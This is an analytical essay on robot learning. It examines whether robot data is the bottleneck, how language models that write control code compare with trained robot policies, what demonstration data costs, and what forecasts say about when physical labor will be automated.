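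### Whether robot data is still the bottleneck

Language models sold mainly for writing, coding and office work now outrank policies trained on thousands of hours of robot data, so knowledge of objects, space and programming can evidently replace some of that experience. This counts against the strongest version of Xiaomi's conclusion, drawn from its experiments, that data was the main bottleneck. The companies that record hundreds of thousands of hours of manual work act on a similar belief.

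How much it replaces depends on what the language models were trained on, and Playground suggests that laboratories may have started training them specifically for robot use. These models control robots by writing code, so their robot skill should follow their coding skill. Across 21 models it mostly does, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but the newest leaders are well above the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which multiplies its odds by nine, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 190 points higher, which triples them.

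Comparing two model families supports the same conclusion. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose by 7 and the robot rating by 317 points. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose by 20 and the robot rating by only 70 points. General intelligence doesn't explain the difference either, since GPT-6.2 Astra is still 362 points above the trend after Playground controls for it.

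This shows that something other than coding and general ability improved, but Playground acknowledges that public results can't establish whether robot training was responsible. Better spatial reasoning could also explain the gains. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra featured 3D models of houses and a car transmission, and Williams says the jump in spatial reasoning is why people thought of trying the model on robots. If Playground is right, the recent gains come partly from robot data or robot practice, and language models are a new way to use such data, whereas developers can improve robots without collecting robot data if spatial reasoning is responsible.

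The answer matters less for production reliability than it seems, because the language models have made their gains between roughly 10 and 60 percent success. The real robots in earlier sections that came close to or exceeded 99 percent, such as those running GEN-1 and RL-100, had training data from the task itself or practiced it, as far as their developers have described the training. No published test has yet shown a language model reaching 99 or 99.9 percent on a real robot without such data or practice.

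Language models could also supply the missing data by controlling a robot while it records the successful attempts. At present, their demonstrations cost more than a person's. At $5 per attempt and 90 percent success, Toloka's robot would produce a demonstration for about $5.60. In the crate-stacking study described earlier, a person took about four and a half minutes per demonstration, which costs about $2.30 at a wage of $30 an hour. On RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks, a demonstration from a language model would cost $115. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to build simulations and generate training data in them, where failed attempts break nothing and nobody has to reset the scene.

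The programs that the models write may be more useful to factories than the models' direct control. A finished program can run on the robot with few or no further calls to the language model, which removes most of the delay and the token cost. An engineer can also read it, find the line that caused a failure and change it, which nobody can do with a neural network. Robots' Last Exam reports that the programs it tested still called GPT-6 Astra at certain stages to locate objects, and that they failed about one time in seven on the real robot. To raise them to 99.9% reliability, someone would have to find each remaining cause of failure and write code to handle it, as with any conventional robot program. A language model could write much of that code at little cost.

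## What the evidence implies for timelines to automated physical labor

The power laws in the earlier sections give the amount of data needed to add another nine of reliability. To estimate when robots will reach it, we also need to know how fast the supply of data is growing.

### From data to calendar time

Generalist's dataset grew from 270,000 hours in November 2025, when the company published *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, to over 500,000 five months later. If that growth was exponential, the doubling time was

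5 × log 2 / log(500/270) ≈ 5.6 months.

Gaining a nine that needs M times as much data then takes about 5.6 × log₂ M months. The last column of the table shows how long it would take if the company instead added a steady 10,000 hours a week to its 500,000 hours.

| Data multiplier per nine | Where the multiplier comes from | Data doubles every 5.6 months | Steady 10,000 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
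| 25 | Simulated peg, 10 mm clearance | 26 months | 23 years |
| 100 | Any task with α = 0.5 | 37 months | 95 years |
| 2,000 | Xiaomi's pretraining, new places | 5 years | 1,900 years |
| 180,000 | Simulated peg, 4 mm clearance | Over 8 years | 170,000 years |

Generalist's two figures fit either column. In November 2025 the company was collecting over 10,000 hours a week, and 22 weeks at that rate would have brought the total to about 490,000 hours. Generalist described its collection as accelerating, but two data points aren't enough to show exponential growth.

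The multipliers are just as uncertain. Two of them come from a single simulated task and measure demonstrations of that task. But Generalist's hours are general pretraining data, which has usually improved reliability less per hour.

The model also assumes that only the amount of data increases, but developers improve other things at the same time. GEN-1 cut average failures 36-fold in five months, a rate of one nine every three months. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* describes a Xiaomi robot that inserts self-tapping nuts. Its success rate rose from 90.2 to 98 percent in about four months, a rate of one nine every six months. Both rates are much faster than the one in the first row of the table, but the success rates started at 64 and 90 percent, and early nines may be easier to gain. Karpathy recalls two or three nines in five years at Tesla, all beyond the first, which works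 out to 20 to 30 months each.

It therefore seems reasonable to guess that a dedicated team working on a narrow task would need six months to three years to add each nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, with later nines taking closer to three years.

### How fast the supply of data is growing

Teleoperation grows only as fast as its workforce, but the equipment has become much cheaper. According to *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a mobile kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost.

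Wearable devices and video let people collect training data without a robot. *EgoScale* (2026) used 20,854 hours of first-person video, then about 50 hours of matched human recordings and only 4 hours of robot data. Four months later, *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) used 32,041 hours of human recordings, but only about 1,000 of those hours included wrist views, which improved success in several of the experiments described earlier.

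Figure's *Introducing Index* describes a far larger effort, an app that pays people to film themselves doing chores and jobs. In its first four months, users uploaded over 16 million videos and earned $15 million, or about 94 cents per video. The app was taking in 30 minutes of video every second, enough to match the size of GEN-1's whole dataset in twelve days. Figure had first tried to buy data, but found that vendors could not supply enough at the quality and variety it wanted.

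Figure has committed over $1 billion to data and computing over twelve months and aims to collect 100 times as much video. A full year at that rate would yield 1.6 billion hours. Spread over those hours, $1 billion would come to about 63 cents per hour, including computing, so Figure would have to spend much more or find people willing to film their ordinary work for very little pay.

The useful supply is also smaller than the raw uploads, because Figure discards poor, fraudulent and near-duplicate clips. The variety of the remaining clips may matter more than their total hours, since new objects and environments improved success most in experiments by Lin and colleagues. Figure counts 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments in every 1,000 hours.

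An early result suggests that the video helps. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that the video raised success at chores in 30 unfamiliar homes from 9 to 56 percent, with the same robot, task data and model design. By then the app was receiving 55 minutes of video per second. The gain is large for a household robot, but it cut failures by only about half, or a third of a nine. Koetsier asks whether Figure can reach 95 percent within a few more months. That would take a further ninefold cut in failures, which would require about 1,400 times as much data with Xiaomi's exponent of about 0.3.

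### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, doubts that robot data collection can soon match the scale of the data behind large vision-language models. He estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind one such model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, and many people and robots had spent almost a year collecting it. At that pace, a robot dataset of the same size as the model's would take about 100,000 years to collect.

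Goldberg sees problems with using simulation or online video as training data. Simulation works well for walking and backflips, but it gets friction and the bending of materials slightly wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can reliably recover precise finger movements from flat images.

The proposed alternative combines learning with conventional engineering, such as motion planning based on geometry and physics. Engineers can test and repair each part of such a system separately. This makes a robot reliable enough to sell, and it then collects data while it works. Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 robot-years of data. That is about 520 packages an hour per machine, much faster than the 30-second cycle assumed in earlier examples. Goldberg says each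 machine still drops a few packages an hour. Three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4 percent, which is evidently enough for a business when people are there to help.

It is less clear whether such fleets can supply the data for general-purpose robots. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* points out that companies usually reach the 97 to 99.9 percent reliability that real work requires by restricting the task. The robots then meet few new situations and rarely fail in ways worth learning from. Twenty-two years of sorting parcels may help a robot stack parcels, as Goldberg suggests, but it would teach the robot little about fitting a pipe. Homes offer more variety, and some companies already have remote operators take over when a home robot gets stuck.

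Other roboticists reply that Goldberg's figure assumes far too little parallel work. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* sets a target of 2 trillion useful pieces of data, about what the language model Llama 2 learned from. One robot producing ten a second would need over 6,000 years, which the essay raises to 70,000 to allow for idle and uninformative time. It then divides by 1,000 robots, by 10 for simulation and by 10 for human video:

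70,000 / (1,000 × 10 × 10) = 0.7 years.

The essay estimates that the project would cost about a billion dollars. It acknowledges that the two factors of 10, from simulation and human video, multiply only if robots learn different things from each. If the hard part is the physics of contact between gripper and object, simulation and human video might not replace much robot data.

Joel Jang, an NVIDIA researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* (2026) that people are the only data source that can grow large enough, since 8 billion of them are each awake for about 16 hours a day. Jang expects models trained on 100 million hours of first-person video within a few years. That is 200 times the size of GEN-1's dataset, but still only about 11,000 years of video.

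The data supply has already grown much faster than Goldberg's calculation assumed. GEN-1's dataset contains 57 years of data. At 55 minutes of video per second, Figure would receive 100,000 years of video in about 30 years. At the planned 100 times its original rate, it would need about seven months. The gap in quantity could therefore close this decade.

It is harder to say what closing the data gap would achieve. Video lacks the forces and exact movements that Goldberg considers essential, and Jang agrees that they are missing. Jang also says that current robots attempt roughly the right motion on new tasks but don't carry it out accurately or reliably. The 100,000-year figure is based on how much data language models consumed, so it is weak evidence of how much a robot needs. RL-100 used an average of about 14 hours of robot data per task and had no failures in its tests. The gap hardly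 matters for a single task, but even 100,000 years of video might be too little for all physical work.

The two camps disagree mainly about speed. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* also concludes that it will "eventually" do so.

### Forecasts with dates

Playground has made the most specific forecast, which covers the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC. The best language model now finishes about one in ten of these tasks. If progress continues for a year at its pace since September 2026, Playground expects the best model to finish about nine in ten by November 2027, taking roughly 3 minutes and costing $12 per task. If progress follows the slower trend of the past two years, Playground expects the best model to finish about one in four by then.

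Playground stops there, but its trends can be extended. Going from one in ten to nine in ten multiplies the odds of success by 81, and going from one in ten to a quarter multiplies them by 3. If the odds kept growing by those factors every year, the model would reach these success rates:

| Trend | 90% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|
| Pace since September 2026 | November 2027 | End of 2028 |
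| Two-year pace | Late 2030 | Early 2035 |

The six-year difference in the last column comes entirely from the choice of trend, and the faster trend is based on only three months of data. Playground measured no progress on precision tasks for a year, then the leader's odds of success rose 21-fold in three months. Both trends assume that the error rate can keep falling without reaching a floor, and a benchmark with 10 percent success can't show whether such a floor exists.

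The roboticist Benjie Holson told Scientific American in 2026 that home robots are at least six years away, or 2032 at the earliest. Holson lowered the estimate from at least 15 years after seeing robots do useful things in human spaces much sooner than expected. Holson still considers reliability and safety the main obstacles, because each step toward handling new conditions seems to take ten times as much data.

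Goldberg is more pessimistic. In a September 2025 interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, Goldberg rejected predictions that humanoids would soon work as surgeons or butlers, saying this would not happen in two years, five years "or even 10 years". Goldberg also thinks skilled trades will be safe from automation for a long time.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, predicts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026) that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond January 1, 2036.

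Most of these robots lack the sense of touch that human hands have. Holson had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras. A wrist camera shows the rubber fingertips and the bread deforming, which lets the policy roughly estimate the force. But Rivière and Denain report that these robots succeeded only about 52 percent of the time on average across Holson's challenges. Cameras are therefore enough for a demonstration, but if some failures depend on forces that produce no visible change, the error rate could stay well above 0.1 percent even with more training data.

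Brooks and Playground could both be right. A robot could finish nearly every task on a benchmark in 2028 and still be far clumsier than a person at the thousands of tasks the benchmark leaves out.

### Past predictions and self-driving cars

Past forecasts have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In September 2025, Holson published 15 challenges for humanoids and expected the hardest to take 12 to 18 months. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within about three months. Brooks, who is known for scepticism, reviewed his 2018 technology predictions this January and found them slightly too optimistic overall. These are only two cases, but they fit a common pattern in which demonstrations come sooner than expected while dependable products take longer.

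Self-driving cars are the usual example of that delay. Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson could not buy a ride until 2024. If Physical Intelligence's demonstrations of late 2025 correspond to Waymo's in 2009, home robots would become available in about 2040, after the same 15-year delay.

There are good reasons to expect robots to reach production reliability faster than self-driving cars did. Waymo needed extreme reliability before it could operate without a driver because a car's mistake can kill someone, whereas a robot that drops a towel can pick it up again. A factory can also put a fence around its robot and keep the lighting constant, while a car company can't control the streets. And robots now get basic perception from pretrained models, as Patel pointed out to Karpathy.

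Other differences favor cars. Rivière and Denain observe that a robot can be 10 cm off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation transfer to the real world more reliably than manipulation skills do. Driving is a single, very valuable task, so every mile of data helps with the same problem. Physical work consists of thousands of tasks, most of which are not valuable enough individually to fund 15 years of development.

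The comparison therefore works best for home robots, which work in uncontrolled surroundings and can hurt people, and is a poor guide to robots that pack boxes behind a fence.

### Three dates that forecasts confuse

"Automated physical labor" can mean at least three things, which need different levels of reliability. The figures below are rough.

| What robots do | Reliability needed | Help from people |
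|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks in controlled sites | 99% to 99.9% in familiar conditions, and up to 99.98% of cycles without help on a car line | Attendants on site |
| Many tasks in varied places | 90% to 99% in places the robot has never seen | Frequent, often remote |
| Most physical work | 99.9% or more, including rare situations | Almost none |

Robots already do some narrow tasks commercially where mistakes do little harm. Besides the warehouse robots described earlier, Rivière and Denain report that Dyna Robotics' machines folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent passed quality checks. In a separate 24-hour run, a Dyna robot folded more than 850 napkins with 99.4 percent success and no human intervention. Tests in familiar conditions and counts from production lines are the relevant evidence for such tasks. If each additional nine of reliability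 takes half a year to three years, a task that now works 99 percent of the time would reach 99.9 percent between 2027 and 2029. The last row of the calendar model suggests that tight-tolerance assembly could take much longer.

Robots at this stage might replace fewer workers than expected. Rivière and Denain describe the view that manufacturers have already split their work into steps that simple machines can do and jobs that need people to think, so manual dexterity is seldom the bottleneck. But cheaper, more general robots could reach small firms that cannot afford a custom assembly line.

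For many tasks in varied places, the most important factors are how often a robot succeeds in unfamiliar conditions and how much work it takes to rescue it when it fails. Suppose a robot attempts 20 chores an hour and a remote operator needs three minutes to fix each failure. One operator could look after 20 robots at 95 percent success, but only two at the 56 percent that Figure reached. Loki Robotics already works this way on a small scale. According to Rivière and Denain, its cleaning robots have run eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, with people steering them through many of the unusual cases.

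Going from 56 to 95 percent requires about one more nine of reliability. At Xiaomi's multiplier of 2,000, the calendar model gives a date of about 2031 for that, close to Holson's earliest date of 2032. Better methods could bring the date forward by several years, and Playground's faster trend would. But as of spring 2026, Fu had yet to see a robot that could move cheaply to a new factory line and run for days without intervention (*Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, 2026).

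The forecasts by Goldberg and Brooks mostly concern the third stage. Little direct evidence exists about it, because robots still fail at most complete jobs in unfamiliar settings, as they did in Robots' Last Exam. Rivière and Denain found that no robot had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta or a salad, and that robots had completed only parts of furniture assembly. Construction sites are even harder, because they change every day and nobody can arrange them around a robot.

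Video alone is very unlikely to make robots reliable enough for production. If Xiaomi's power law held, going from its 75 percent success in new places to 99.9 percent would take about 100 million times as much data, or 2 trillion hours. That is roughly the total waking hours of 8 billion people over two weeks. Automating most physical work sooner therefore depends on reliability improving much more with each increase in data, for example because robots learn from their own failures on many different jobs. The steepest improvements so far have come from practice on single tasks, and nobody has yet shown them across hundreds of tasks at once.
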